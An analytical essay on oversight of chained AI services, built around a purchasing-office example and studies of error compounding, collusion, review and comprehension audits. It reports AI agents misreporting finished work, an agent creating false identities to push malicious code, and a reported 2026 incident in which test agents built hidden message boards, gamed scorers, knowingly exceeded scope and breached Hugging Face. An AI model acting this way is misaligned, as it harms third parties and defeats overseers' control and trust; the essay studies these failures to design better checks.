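Errors usually stop a chain of services from working rather than redirect it. If each of the ten calls in the purchasing office succeeds 95 percent of the time, about four purchases in ten fail, but for unrelated reasons. One specification leaves out the voltage, and another purchase stalls because the contract names the wrong firm. Such failures cost money, but a scheme needs several steps to go wrong in ways that fit together.

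Independent errors hardly ever add up to a scheme. Suppose a purchase is effectively rigged when the specification, the supplier search, the bid scoring and the vetting all wrongly favour the same firm. If each of those services makes an error 5 percent of the time, and each error favours one of twenty firms at random, all four wrongly favour the same firm in fewer than one purchase in a billion. In an office that makes 400 purchases a year, this would happen about once every three million years on average.

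The chance is much higher if the errors have something in common. If every error favours the same well-known firm, it rises to about 6 in a million. If an outdated supplier file also makes all four services fail together, it is 5 percent, or twenty purchases a year. So the objection is right about random errors, and the remaining question is what could make errors favour the same outcome.

### Do long chains break or drift?

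*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026), from Microsoft Research, reports the closest experiment to a chain of bounded services. The researchers gave 19 language models real documents from 52 fields, such as ledgers, recipes and subtitles, and asked for a series of edits, each followed by its reverse. For example, a model would split a ledger into separate files by type of expense and then merge them again. A perfect model would reproduce the original, so the researchers could measure the damage without writing out correct answers. Each step was a separate session with no memory of the previous one, and a full run had twenty steps.

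By the end, the three best models had lost or corrupted about 25 percent of the content on average, and the average across all 19 models was 50 percent. About 80 percent of the damage came from occasional rounds in which a document lost at least 10 points out of 100, and about half of the runs with Claude Opus 4.6 had no such round. That model kept 94 percent of the content over the first two steps. At that rate, it would have had 55 percent left after twenty steps, but it had 73 percent, probably because some documents survived nearly every edit while others were badly damaged.

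This fits the objection, since most of the damage came from large breaks rather than steady drift. But a clerk might miss those breaks. Weaker models mostly deleted content, which leaves a gap, while the best models mostly left the content in place but got it wrong. The test also can't show whether the errors tended in one direction, because it measured only how far a document ended up from the original. A model that converted prices to euros and back at the same wrong rate would get a perfect score. Models are also improving quickly at such work. GPT 4o kept 15 percent of the content after twenty steps, and GPT 5.4, released sixteen months later, kept 72 percent.

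Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single AI agents with teams of agents in 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, all with the same computing budget. Errors in the working records grew most, to 17.2 times the single-agent level, in teams whose members worked separately and whose work was combined without anyone comparing it first. In teams with a coordinating agent that checked the work first, errors grew to 4.4 times the single-agent level.

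The effect on finished tasks was much smaller. Single agents failed 53 percent of the time and the uncoordinated teams 63 percent, or 1.2 times as often. Once the researchers accounted for other differences between the teams, the growth in errors didn't reliably predict which teams would succeed. Teams that checked their own work, through a coordinator or by debate, made 23 percent fewer factual errors than single agents, so errors don't have to compound, even without people. On a planning task in which each step depended on earlier ones, every kind of team did 39 to 70 percent worse than a single agent.

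The teams in these tests mostly failed by not completing the task, which again looks like breaking. But the researchers scored whether the agents reached each task's known goal, so a chain that competently did something nobody had asked for would also count as a failure.

### Errors that lean the same way

Errors are correlated when they tend to occur together or be in the same direction. Suppose each of the ten purchasing services pads the amount it passes on by 3 percent, for example by rounding up a forecast or allowing for a little growth in a specification. After ten steps the amount is 34 percent too high (1.03^10 ≈ 1.34), and a $50,000 purchase costs about $67,200.

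Suppose instead that each service is right on average but typically misses by 3 percent, either too high or too low. Some errors cancel, so the typical error after ten steps is only about 9.5 percent (3 percent times the square root of ten). Over a year of 400 purchases, these errors nearly cancel out in the total.

| Steps | Every step 3% too high | Typical independent error | Typical independent error in the average of 400 purchases |
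|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 3% | 0.15% |
| 4 | 13% | 6% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 34% | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| 50 | 338% | 21% | 1.1% |

On a budget of $20 million, the shared padding costs the office about $6.9 million a year, while the independent errors typically change the total by about $95,000. Even if each service padded by only half a percent, the office would overspend by about 5 percent every year, and nobody could tell the padding from ordinary error by looking at a single purchase.

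Assuming ten steps of padding is pessimistic, because some steps, such as matching an invoice to a delivery note, shouldn't change the amount. If only four of the services handle quantities, the excess is 13 percent.

Services could easily come to share such a bias. People complain when their office runs out of chairs but not when it has a few spare, so a model that learns from complaints will learn to round up. If the same model performs all ten tasks, it may round up in all of them. AI systems can also share blind spots, as when every reviewer in Litvak's test missed the same seven deletions. Checks between services help with some of these problems. In the tests by Kim and colleagues, accumulated numerical errors from rounding and unit conversion fell from a baseline of 21 to 24 percent to about 18 percent in teams that checked their work. They rose to 26 percent in the most elaborate teams,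 which combined a coordinator with direct messages between members.

### Keeping the answers people like

Random errors can push a result in one direction when people choose which ones to keep. Suppose five forecasting services are right on average as a group, but each consistently comes out high or low, typically by about 3 percent. Department heads prefer high forecasts because these protect next year's budget, so the office keeps the service that forecasts highest. On average, its forecasts will be 3.5 percent too high. If the office links ten services chosen this way, the errors compound and the final amount will be about 41 percent too high, though no developer built in a bias and nobody wanted to waste money.

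This only works if the tendencies last. If each service's errors were unrelated to its earlier ones, the service that was most generous last month would be no more generous than the others next month. But people can also select one output at a time, and then it doesn't matter where the errors come from.

A person who passes work between AI services can make random errors lean in one direction without meaning to. Suppose a service forecasts the supplies an office will need, and each forecast is equally likely to be 10 percent too high or 10 percent too low. The clerk who checks the forecasts remembers the complaints when the office last ran out, so she sends back 60 percent of the low ones and only 10 percent of the high ones, and the service tries again. Of the forecasts she passes on, 69 percent are too high, and the average forecast is 3.8 percent too high. This bias comes from her conscientious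 checking and would not arise if a script forwarded every forecast unread.

Drexler describes something similar on the scale of an economy. AI systems, like other software, avoid being discarded by being useful, and they gain resources by competing for customers, or through theft and fraud. He calls these tendencies "tropisms", the biological term for movements such as a plant's growth towards light. Together, he says, they would push towards self-preservation and acquiring resources even if no AI system had those goals. He warns against attributing a will to the whole, which would be like attributing one to an ecosystem.

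That is a good reason not to expect such a system to plot. It is less reassuring about harm, because the purchasing office loses the same money whether or not anything intended the loss. Drexler expects competition to favour advice that pleases clients, so what happened to the forecasts would probably not surprise him.

### When a false record becomes evidence

Chance can also push errors in one direction if services learn from the results of earlier purchases. Suppose two firms are equally good, and each starts with one favourable entry in the office's supplier file. The search service picks each firm with a probability equal to its share of the favourable entries, and each purchase adds one entry for the chosen firm. Mathematicians call this process a Pólya urn. In the long run, every split between the two firms is equally likely, so there is a 50 percent chance that one will win at least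 three quarters of the contracts. If the service ignored the file and picked at random, either firm would almost never win more than 60 percent of 400 contracts.

A few early wins can therefore leave the office dependent on one supplier even though neither firm was better, much as the extra points for compatible equipment did.

Episodic deception makes this worse. Suppose the vetting service can't open a supplier's delivery history but reports "no late deliveries" anyway, much as the compliance service did with the annex. The report goes into the supplier file, and when the firm bids again, the service finds it and repeats it. After five purchases, the file contains five clean reports that look like separate pieces of evidence but all come from one attachment the service never opened. Each false report helped the service only in its own episode, but together they can keep the office buying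 from an unreliable supplier for years.

*From Spark to Fire* (2026) studied how a false statement spreads through a team of AI agents. The researchers planted an error in the first agent's instructions and tracked the share of agents that adopted it. Where agents worked in a chain, the error advanced one step at a time. In more connected teams, an agent could receive the same error from several others. In a simplified version of the paper's model, an agent is more likely to adopt the error when more colleagues repeat it. If each colleague independently has a 20 percent chance of persuading the agent, the chance that at least one of four succeeds is 59 percent. The same arithmetic makes a visible fault more likely to be caught when more clerks see it, but here it helps the error survive. Because the researchers planted the error themselves, the experiment is better evidence of how falsehoods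 spread than of how often they arise.

Agents do produce false records without anyone planting them. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues describe two weeks in February 2026 when twenty AI researchers tried to make a small group of agents misbehave. The agents ran continuously, stored memories in files, and had email accounts and broad control over their own virtual computers. In several of the paper's eleven cases, an agent reported finishing a task when the state of the computer showed otherwise. One agent promised to keep a secret for someone other than its owner but had no tool for deleting the email that contained it, so it disabled its own email program and reported success without properly checking that the secret was gone.

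Unsafe practices also spread from one agent to another. But Shapira and colleagues set out to find weaknesses rather than estimate how often they occur, and they gave the agents more freedom than the software's own security advice recommends. The agents also showed little initiative. They acted mostly when people prompted them, and often asked for instructions even after being told to act on their own. This is some evidence that connecting agents is not enough to produce a long unintended project.

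### The problem of many hands

When many people contribute to a result, it can be hard to hold any of them responsible for it. In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. Suppose the purchasing office tells its staff to report any service that changes an amount by more than 5 percent. Each service adds 3 percent, so nobody has anything to report, but the office still buys a third too much. The employee in charge of each service can prove that it follows the rule.

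Dividing the work removes the person who would have compared the last figure with the first, though it doesn't push errors in any direction. It can also make people less likely to speak up. One manager responsible for the whole purchase might question a strange total 60 percent of the time. If ten employees share that responsibility and each would question the total only 5 percent of the time, the chance that anyone does falls to 40 percent.

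Australia's Robodebt scheme is the best-known case of a government automating a hand-off that people used to check. From 2015 to 2019, software that didn't use advanced AI compared the yearly incomes in tax records with the fortnightly incomes people had reported while receiving welfare. Officials had previously looked into discrepancies, for example by asking employers for pay records. Under Robodebt, recipients had to explain them. If they didn't, the software could treat their yearly income as if it had been earned evenly over the year and demand repayment on that basis.

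Suppose someone earned 26,000 Australian dollars in six months of work, then spent six months unemployed and reported no income for that time. The software would spread the earnings evenly over 26 fortnights, giving 1,000 dollars for each, including the thirteen in which the person earned nothing. It would then calculate a debt, even though the income record and the person's reports were both correct. For people who claimed benefits only while out of work, the mistake always favoured the government, and because the software used the same method for everyone, the mistakes added up instead of cancelling.

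A Federal Court judgment in 2021 found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least 1.76 billion dollars from about 433,000 people and collected about 751 million of it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission heard evidence about people who killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

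Robodebt shows how much harm a shared error can do when nobody has to examine each case, but it is only partly an example of harm that nobody intended. Government lawyers advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging incomes in this way was inconsistent with the law. Staff who handled the debts told their managers that the calculations were wrong, and a tribunal repeatedly rejected debts based on averaging. The Royal Commission found that officials had failed to act on such warnings and had misled others about the scheme's legality. Few officials may have wanted false debts, but some had good reason to know the scheme was producing them. Bringing clerks back into the process would have helped only if managers had listened to them.

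### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had given the agents separate hacking exercises and intended to isolate them from one another and from the internet. Their runs did not stay separate, even though no person carried results between them. This suggests that long projects don't always need people to link separate runs.

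OpenAI's technical report traces the coordination to May. During training, an agent needed a file it couldn't reach, so it left a note in a shared software store asking other agents for it. Other agents found such notes and left their own, and the store became a message board. Eastland, in *OpenAI's models secretly joined forces months ahead of hacking Hugging Face*, reports that mistakes had made some of the tasks impossible. In one case, OpenAI's staff had forgotten to upload a file.

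OpenAI took the compromised store offline in early July, and within days agents had built another board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines what happened next. The investigators were two employees of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a contractor for the safety group Redwood Research. Shivam summarises their figures in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the activity against Hugging Face. One agent issued hundreds of assignments, and the recipients often delegated parts of the work to other agents.

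The agents didn't set out to attack Hugging Face. Many had concluded that their exercises were impossible and were looking for another way to get the answer or fool the automatic scorer. They then inferred that Hugging Face might hold material that would help.

Much of this resembles the purchasing office. Agents built on one another's discoveries and treated what others were doing as a reason to continue. SC Media's *OpenAI reveals agents planned ‘collective attacks’ via secret ‘message board’* (2026) quotes the reasoning of an agent that recognised an attack as outside its intended scope but added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Training may also have selected for using the board. According to OpenAI, the agents that rebuilt it ran on a model that had trained while the first one was available. If using the board helped agents finish their tasks, training may have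 rewarded the habit, which would have carried it from one run to the next without any stored message.

Responsibility for responding to the problem was spread across many people at OpenAI. One team saw an agent using the message board in late May. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to the board, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. Even after an outage on 4 July, the leaders handling incidents didn't recognise the board's significance, and testing resumed on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a series of warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, and then paused some of its training.

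No person intended the attack. TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* quotes OpenAI's report, which says that agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed". But once the agents had the board, they shared tools, divided up the work and knowingly went beyond their instructions, so these weren't innocent errors that happened to fit together. The incident is strong evidence that separate runs can link themselves without a person, but much weaker evidence that ordinary mistakes can add up to a plot.

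The incident also took place under unusual conditions. OpenAI had turned off several safeguards to measure how well the models could hack, and it says the safeguards in its products would have recognised the activity as unsafe. OpenAI isn't a neutral source, since its own agents did the damage. The outside investigators don't settle whether the claim is true, because OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

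In another test that summer, an agent needed a person's approval. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found 19 actions outside the intended scope in 10 of 122 test runs. In one run, an agent created false identities and pressed a maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code, which the maintainer rejected. This human check stopped a step that no person had planned, but one refusal can't show how often people would refuse.

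Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told the magazine that describing such agents as "going rogue" can obscure the human decisions behind an incident. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she said. People chose the exercises, switched off the safeguards and left the agents without close monitoring, so the harm was foreseeable, though not necessarily intended.

### Is collusion fragile?

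Drexler argued in 2019 that deceptive collusion among AI systems would be "fragile and easily disrupted". He was discussing highly capable systems that answer questions, and he wanted to use some of them to check others. He reasoned that collusion gets harder when there are more participants, when they are more diverse, and when fewer defectors can ruin the plan. It also gets harder when each system makes a single decision that the others can't see, and when the systems lack common knowledge of their situation. He thought developers would usually create such conditions anyway, because using varied systems to propose and criticise answers improves the answers.

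| What makes collusion harder | OpenAI's agents in July 2026 | Purchasing office that uses one model |
|---|---|---|
| Many participants | Yes, about 1,200 | Ten calls per purchase |
| One defector can ruin the plan | No, the attack went ahead without about 500 of them | Only if a service can block the purchase |
| Diverse histories and aims | Partly, with different tasks but related models | No |
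| Single decisions that others can't see | No, the message board kept a record | Yes, unless services share a file |
| No common knowledge of the situation | No, agents described it to one another | Yes, unless services share a file |

The number of agents involved did not protect Hugging Face, because no single agent's cooperation was essential. As with human accomplices, a larger group is more likely to include one that exposes the plan. But an agent that merely declined to take part did not stop the others, and larger numbers then made success more likely because only one agent had to find each weakness.

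Giving the agents different tasks didn't help much either. SC Media reports that agents running different models and doing different evaluations used the same board and reasoned that helping the group could save everyone time. Drexler's idea of diversity is more demanding and includes systems with opposing aims. Nobody had assigned any of these agents to find fault with the others, so the incident didn't test his main safeguard.

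The attack doesn't refute Drexler's argument that collusion fails under certain conditions, since most of those conditions were absent. But it is evidence against his confidence that they are easy to maintain. OpenAI intended to isolate its agents, yet a shared tool for installing software connected them. The coordination also wasn't easy to disrupt, since the agents rebuilt their message board after OpenAI removed the first one.

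Diversity may also reduce performance more than he expected. In a small set of trials by Kim and colleagues, teams that mixed models under a coordinator scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams using only the stronger model. Mixed teams whose models debated one another scored 2 points higher, mostly because of their stronger members. An office that wants good results may therefore prefer to use its best model for everything, which makes shared errors and collusion more likely.

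### From long-running agents to bounded services

OpenAI's agents were bounded in that each had its own task and run, but they also had computers, time to explore and a place to leave text for other runs. A translation service that receives a page, returns a page and stops has none of these. It can pass something to a later service only through the translation, where a clerk could read it. The experiment on corrupted documents is a better guide to such services, and its chains lost information without any sign of coordination.

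Shared bias, selection by approval and false records don't depend on long-running agents. Ten services that never communicate can all round up, and a file of old delivery reports can bias choices toward one supplier for years. These problems usually cause waste, dependence or unfair treatment. A project such as breaking into another company, which requires finding a way around each new obstacle, seems to need something that can notice the obstacle and try again. In July 2026, a large group of agents did this by working through a shared board.

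The purchasing office could give its services such a board without meaning to. Suppose it lets all ten of them add comments to the supplier file, so that the vetting service can flag a firm's late deliveries to the scoring service. Any service can then leave text for any later run. A clerk who still carries every document from one service to the next won't see that text unless she opens the file.

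## What makes a human hand-off worth its delay?

A human check is worth keeping if it prevents more harm than it costs. Suppose a share p of chains contain a harmful fault, a check stops a share d of those faults, and each fault that gets through costs L. If the check costs c, the office gains from it when

p × d × L > c

Suppose managers rig one purchase in 1,000, each rigged purchase costs the office $10,000, and a reviewer stops 60 percent of them. She spends 30 minutes on each purchase at $40 an hour. Ignoring delay and false alarms, her review costs $20 per purchase and saves an average of $6. If one purchase in twenty also contains an honest mistake worth $1,000, and she catches 60 percent of those too, she saves another $30. An office like this would keep her mainly to catch ordinary mistakes, though she would also protect it against rigging. If each rigged purchase cost $10 million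 instead, the same review would save $6,000 per purchase by stopping rigging alone, so the rarity of rigging would matter much less.

### What a real check needs

The value of d depends more on the reviewer's circumstances than on whether the office has a reviewer at all. The reviewer needs enough time to check the material, and a clerk with 90 seconds per file can't read a long annex. The review also has to happen before any irreversible step. An auditor who has all of Friday to read the logs can't stop a payment that left on Tuesday.

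The person making the hand-off also needs the authority to refuse. Without it, a clerk who notices a suspiciously narrow specification can only send a note to the manager who requested it. The manager must not be able to override a refusal on his own, and the clerk must be able to refuse without risking her job.

She has to see enough of the chain too, since no amount of time lets a clerk recognise rigging from the specification alone.

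A second reviewer helps only by catching faults the first one misses. The two are likely to miss the same faults if both read the same AI-written summary, or if the second can see that the first has approved.

Finally, the reviewer has to face some penalty for missing a fault. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who saw themselves as accountable for decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. But a clerk has little reason to check when faults are rare. Suppose she spends 3 minutes checking each file, rigging affects one file in 1,000, and her check would catch it 30 percent of the time. She would then catch one rigged file for every 10,000 minutes of checking, so checking would be worth her while only if the penalty for a miss were at least as bad for her as about a month's work. If only a quarter of misses came to light, the penalty would have to be as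 bad as four months' work.

Such a penalty can backfire if the other conditions are missing. A clerk who can't see enough to tell good files from bad ones may refuse nearly everything, or take the blame when something goes wrong. In the second case, she becomes what the researcher Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", someone accountable for a system she can't understand or control.

The probabilities of most of these conditions multiply. If a reviewer has an 80 percent chance each of looking in time, having the evidence in front of her, recognising it and making her refusal stick, she stops 41 percent of faults. If any of those chances is zero, she stops none.

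### Three places to put a person

The purchasing office could keep a clerk at every hand-off, have one reviewer read the whole file before payment, or let the chain run and have an auditor sample finished purchases. Suppose it makes 400 purchases a year. The clerks spend 3 minutes on each of ten hand-offs, the reviewer spends 30 minutes on each purchase, and the auditor spends two hours on each of 40 randomly chosen purchases.

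| | Clerk at every hand-off | One reviewer before payment | Auditor who samples a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff time per year | 200 hours | 200 hours | 80 hours |
| Delay per purchase | 5 hours | 30 minutes | None |
| False report in one document | Can stop it by checking the source | Can stop it by checking the source | Can find it after payment, if sampled |
| One rigged purchase | Sees one sign at a time | Can stop it | Can find it after payment, if sampled |
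| One contract split into sixteen | Unlikely to notice | Only if she remembers the others | Can find it by comparing purchases |
| Small padding at every step | Unlikely to notice | Can compare the first figure with the last | Can find it in the yearly totals |

For the same wages, the reviewer adds a tenth of the clerks' delay and sees far more of each purchase, provided she reads everything from the forecast onwards and not just the payment schedule. The clerks' remaining advantage is that they can stop an error before nine more services build on it. This matters if the chain does harm before its work reaches the reviewer. A hacking operation can do harm at any step, while a purchase does most of its harm when the money moves.

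The auditor is more likely to catch a manager who rigs many purchases than one who rigs a single purchase. If she recognises 60 percent of the rigged files she opens, a manager who rigs one purchase has a 6 percent chance of exposure. If he rigs thirty of the year's 400, the chance that she catches at least one is about 85 percent. He will already have the money from most of them, but she can stop him from rigging more and perhaps recover some of the loss. This only works if he doesn't know which files she'll open, because he would keep those clean.

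An office could combine the two later placements by having the reviewer read the 100 largest purchases and the auditor sample the rest. This would take about 130 hours if the auditor still opened 40 files. The manager would then have a reason to split large contracts into small ones, so the auditor should look for suppliers with many purchases just under the limit. Neither the auditor nor the reviewer should report to the manager.

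### Reviewers with opposing interests

Drexler's later writing relies on this kind of structure rather than on people who carry files. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he predicts that bottlenecks "will often be broken" as AI lets people replace whole processes or bypass inflexible organisations. He expects control to come from authority, delegation, accountability and review, which institutions already use to manage large projects. Competing AI systems would propose plans, other systems would criticise them, and people would choose among them. Specialised services would then carry out bounded tasks while monitors looked for problems. He argues that such a structure can be trustworthy even if no single component is, just as people reached the Moon without anyone understanding the whole project.

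The roles have to conflict for this to work. In the purchasing office, one service could write the specification while another, built on a different model, searched for good suppliers that the specification excludes. The office could also show the losing bidders how it scored them and wait ten days before signing. A losing bidder gains from finding a fault, like the lawyers who catch an opponent's invented cases, so she may look harder than an employee would. The ten days would delay the purchase far more than the clerks did, but someone with a reason to look for faults would have that time to check the scoring.

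A reader of *The Open Agency Model*, Drexler's online post on the same idea, objected that a system could drift in a bad direction even if every component were ethical, as a corporation of good people sometimes does. The small paddings that add up to a third too much equipment are an example. A critic who compares the last figure with the first would catch that drift, but somebody has to think to assign that comparison. The director, who assigns the roles, can also leave out the critics, so Drexler's structure would do less to protect other people from a dishonest director than to protect an honest director from bad services.

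### Testing whether people understand

A reviewer may approve an output without understanding it, and her signature won't show this. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits to detect this problem at companies that use AI to do AI research. Independent auditors choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to a training method, and study it before telling the people responsible. They then call a meeting at short notice, perhaps ninety minutes long, that resembles a doctoral thesis defense. The contributors explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it could fail. They may use AI to find and display material, but not to answer questions.

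At least one person has to know each important aspect of the work, though nobody has to know them all. The standard is highest for the design, the behaviour of the software and the process that led to it. Contributors need only know the results well, and don't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since nobody in the industry can fully explain that. The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company must pause the release of everything that depends on the work until the contributors fill the gap in their knowledge. A team that failed repeatedly would lose its authority to release anything.

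Auditing only a sample of the work keeps the burden modest if poor understanding is common. If the people responsible would fail an audit on a quarter of all pieces of work, 17 random audits give a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure. If they would fail on only 5 percent, it takes 90 audits to have the same chance, so Bodkin and colleagues suggest also auditing work that shows signs of little human attention.

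One such sign is the drop in review comments that Bodkin and colleagues found in open-source AI projects. By June 2026, reviewers at the 224 organisations they studied wrote 36 percent as many comments per line on AI-assisted changes, and 46 percent as many on other changes, as they had on changes in early 2024, before AI agents were common. Regular contributors were submitting nearly three times as much code by then, so reviewers may have written about as many comments as before, spread over more code. Bodkin and colleagues treat the drop only as a warning sign, and it doesn't prove that anyone understood less.

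This is evidence that companies may need comprehension audits, but not that the audits work. No company has tried one, and the grading standards are untested. Nuclear operators and pilots have to demonstrate their knowledge to examiners, but people understand reactors and aircraft much better than they understand AI models. Auditors who depend on a company for money or access may also hesitate to fail its staff.

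In the purchasing office, an auditor could ask the buyer what the contract's annex requires. A buyer who relied on the false compliance report wouldn't know, so the audit would expose the problem even though every document looked complete. The manager who favoured his cousin would answer very well, because he understands exactly why the specification has its odd dimensions, but his explanation would give the auditor a specific claim to check.

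### Can AI help the reviewer?

AI can reduce the work of review by handling the easy cases or helping people with the hard ones. Human–AI complementarity means that a person and an AI system together do better than either alone. For this to happen, they need to make different mistakes, and the office needs a way to tell which to believe when they disagree.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, describes a hand-off that met both conditions. People and an AI system checked the facts in 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. The AI was right 87.7 percent of the time, compared with 80.6 percent for majority votes of human raters. But the AI's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy. On the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it was right only 60.5 percent of the time, compared with 71.3 percent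 for the human votes. Using the human answers for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent.

Giving the raters search results and quotations from sources for the difficult sentences, without the AI's opinion, raised accuracy further, to 91.3 percent. When raters also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they did better where the AI was right but worse where it was wrong, so they gained little overall.

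These gains are modest and may be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the confidence cut-off using the same sentences on which they reported the results. The best form of help also changed over time. As raters gained practice, their average accuracy without help rose from 75.1 to 82.7 percent. The quotations then made no measurable difference on the hard sentences, and showing raters the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than they were alone.

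A broader study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), had less success. It collected answers from 416 people to 3,957 questions, including whether an AI agent's plan was safe and whether a model was lying. Votes of three people were right 62.5 percent of the time, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right 65.3 percent of the time. On 12.7 percent of all questions, people were right and Sonnet was wrong, so someone who always knew which of them to believe would have scored 78.0 percent.

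No method of choosing between the human and model answers came close to achieving the potential gain. The researchers tried 260 combinations of tasks, people, models and measures of confidence. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results, accuracy was on average 0.3 percentage points below that of the better source alone. The available signals didn't show when to take the human answer.

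AI assistance also reduced the potential gain from handing questions to people. One method showed people three possible answers from Sonnet, each with a short justification. On questions that Sonnet got wrong on its own, people's accuracy fell from 36.7 percent without this help to 20.6 percent with it. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, because they did better on questions that Sonnet got right.

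The loss matters because people can add to Sonnet's accuracy only by correcting its errors. Sonnet was wrong 34.7 percent of the time. If people correct 36.7 percent of those errors, a perfect chooser between their answers and Sonnet's gains 12.7 percentage points over Sonnet alone. If they correct 20.6 percent, it gains at most about 7 points. If they repeat every error Sonnet makes, it gains nothing, even if their own accuracy is unchanged. A reviewer who has become more accurate by agreeing with the AI can therefore be less useful as a check on it.

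People's errors were still less correlated with a model's than a second model's were. The correlation was 0.41 between human and model errors, compared with 0.60 between the errors of Sonnet and Gemini. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison doesn't prove the assistance caused the change in human errors. They also chose tasks on which models often failed, so their accuracy figures don't describe everyday work.

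Both studies support showing the purchasing office's reviewer the source documents before any verdict. Asking her to record her own judgement first may also help, though neither study tested that. Sending her only the cases where the AI is unsure would save time, but she might never see the false compliance report, because the service could express high confidence in it.

### Slowing a chain without messengers

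Even if an office wants delay, it doesn't need people to create it. A scripted purchase takes 60 minutes. If the payment system automatically held each payment for another 420 minutes, every purchase would take a full working day, and an auditor who read the logs daily could see each one before the money left. The hold costs no wages, and the auditor can spend her time checking the purchases. The hold should be controlled by someone other than the purchasing manager, such as the bank, so that the manager can't switch it off.

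Financial exchanges have used automatic pauses for years. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within an hour. The staffs of the two American market regulators described the events in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). According to passages from the report quoted in the journal article *The Flash Crash*, a computer program was selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, a type of future based on the S&P 500 share index. It sold about 35,000 of them between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. as prices fell rapidly. By 2:45:28, waiting buy orders had shrunk to less than 1 percent of their level at the start of the day.

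At that moment, software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) paused trading in the contract for five seconds, which slowed the market without anyone having to carry orders by hand. According to the report, as quoted in Mother Jones (2010), selling pressure eased and buying interest increased during the pause, and prices stabilised when trading resumed.

The pause in futures trading did not stop the program or protect the rest of the market. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the program kept selling until 2:51, by which time the market was rising. SIFMA's *The 10th Anniversary of the Flash Crash* recounts that after the futures recovered, the trouble moved to individual shares because firms that normally stand ready to trade them had paused too.

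A single recovery also can't prove that the pause caused it. More recent support comes from March 2020, when falling prices triggered automatic 15-minute halts across the whole American stock market. The MWCB Working Group reviewed those halts and concluded that they appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm.

The analogy with AI services fails in an important way, because nobody is waiting to correct a rigged purchase. CME Group (2010) explained that its pause let traders enter, change or cancel orders, and so brought in buyers. These buyers had money ready and stood to profit from low prices. Pausing a rigged purchase for five seconds, or five days, achieves nothing unless the office has assigned someone to check it.

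A computer can also detect a collapsing price, but a rigged purchase has no comparable signal. An office could have its software pause when one supplier's share of spending passes 20 percent, which would catch a growing dependence on that supplier but not a manager who keeps the share at 19 percent. And an exchange can stop all trading in its own contracts, while someone who links AI services can switch providers or run a model on his own computers.

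### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Providers must enable those people to understand the system's abilities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

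These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the AI Omnibus, entered into force six days earlier and postponed them. They will now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, credit assessment and law enforcement, from 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review. For high-risk systems built into products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope. Ordinary purchasing isn't one of the listed high-risk uses, so the duties probably wouldn't apply to the office in the example even then.

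Article 14 covers the authority to refuse better than the other conditions for a real check. It sets no minimum time for reviewing each file, and Bodkin and colleagues note that it leaves the required depth of understanding unclear. The oversight duty also applies to each high-risk system separately, so a company could oversee every service in a chain well without anyone being able to see the whole chain.

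Knowing about automation bias may not help much by itself. Jain and colleagues warned their raters in several places that the AI's summary and evidence could be misleading and that its rating could be wrong. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still adopted its errors, which they would have made less often on their own.
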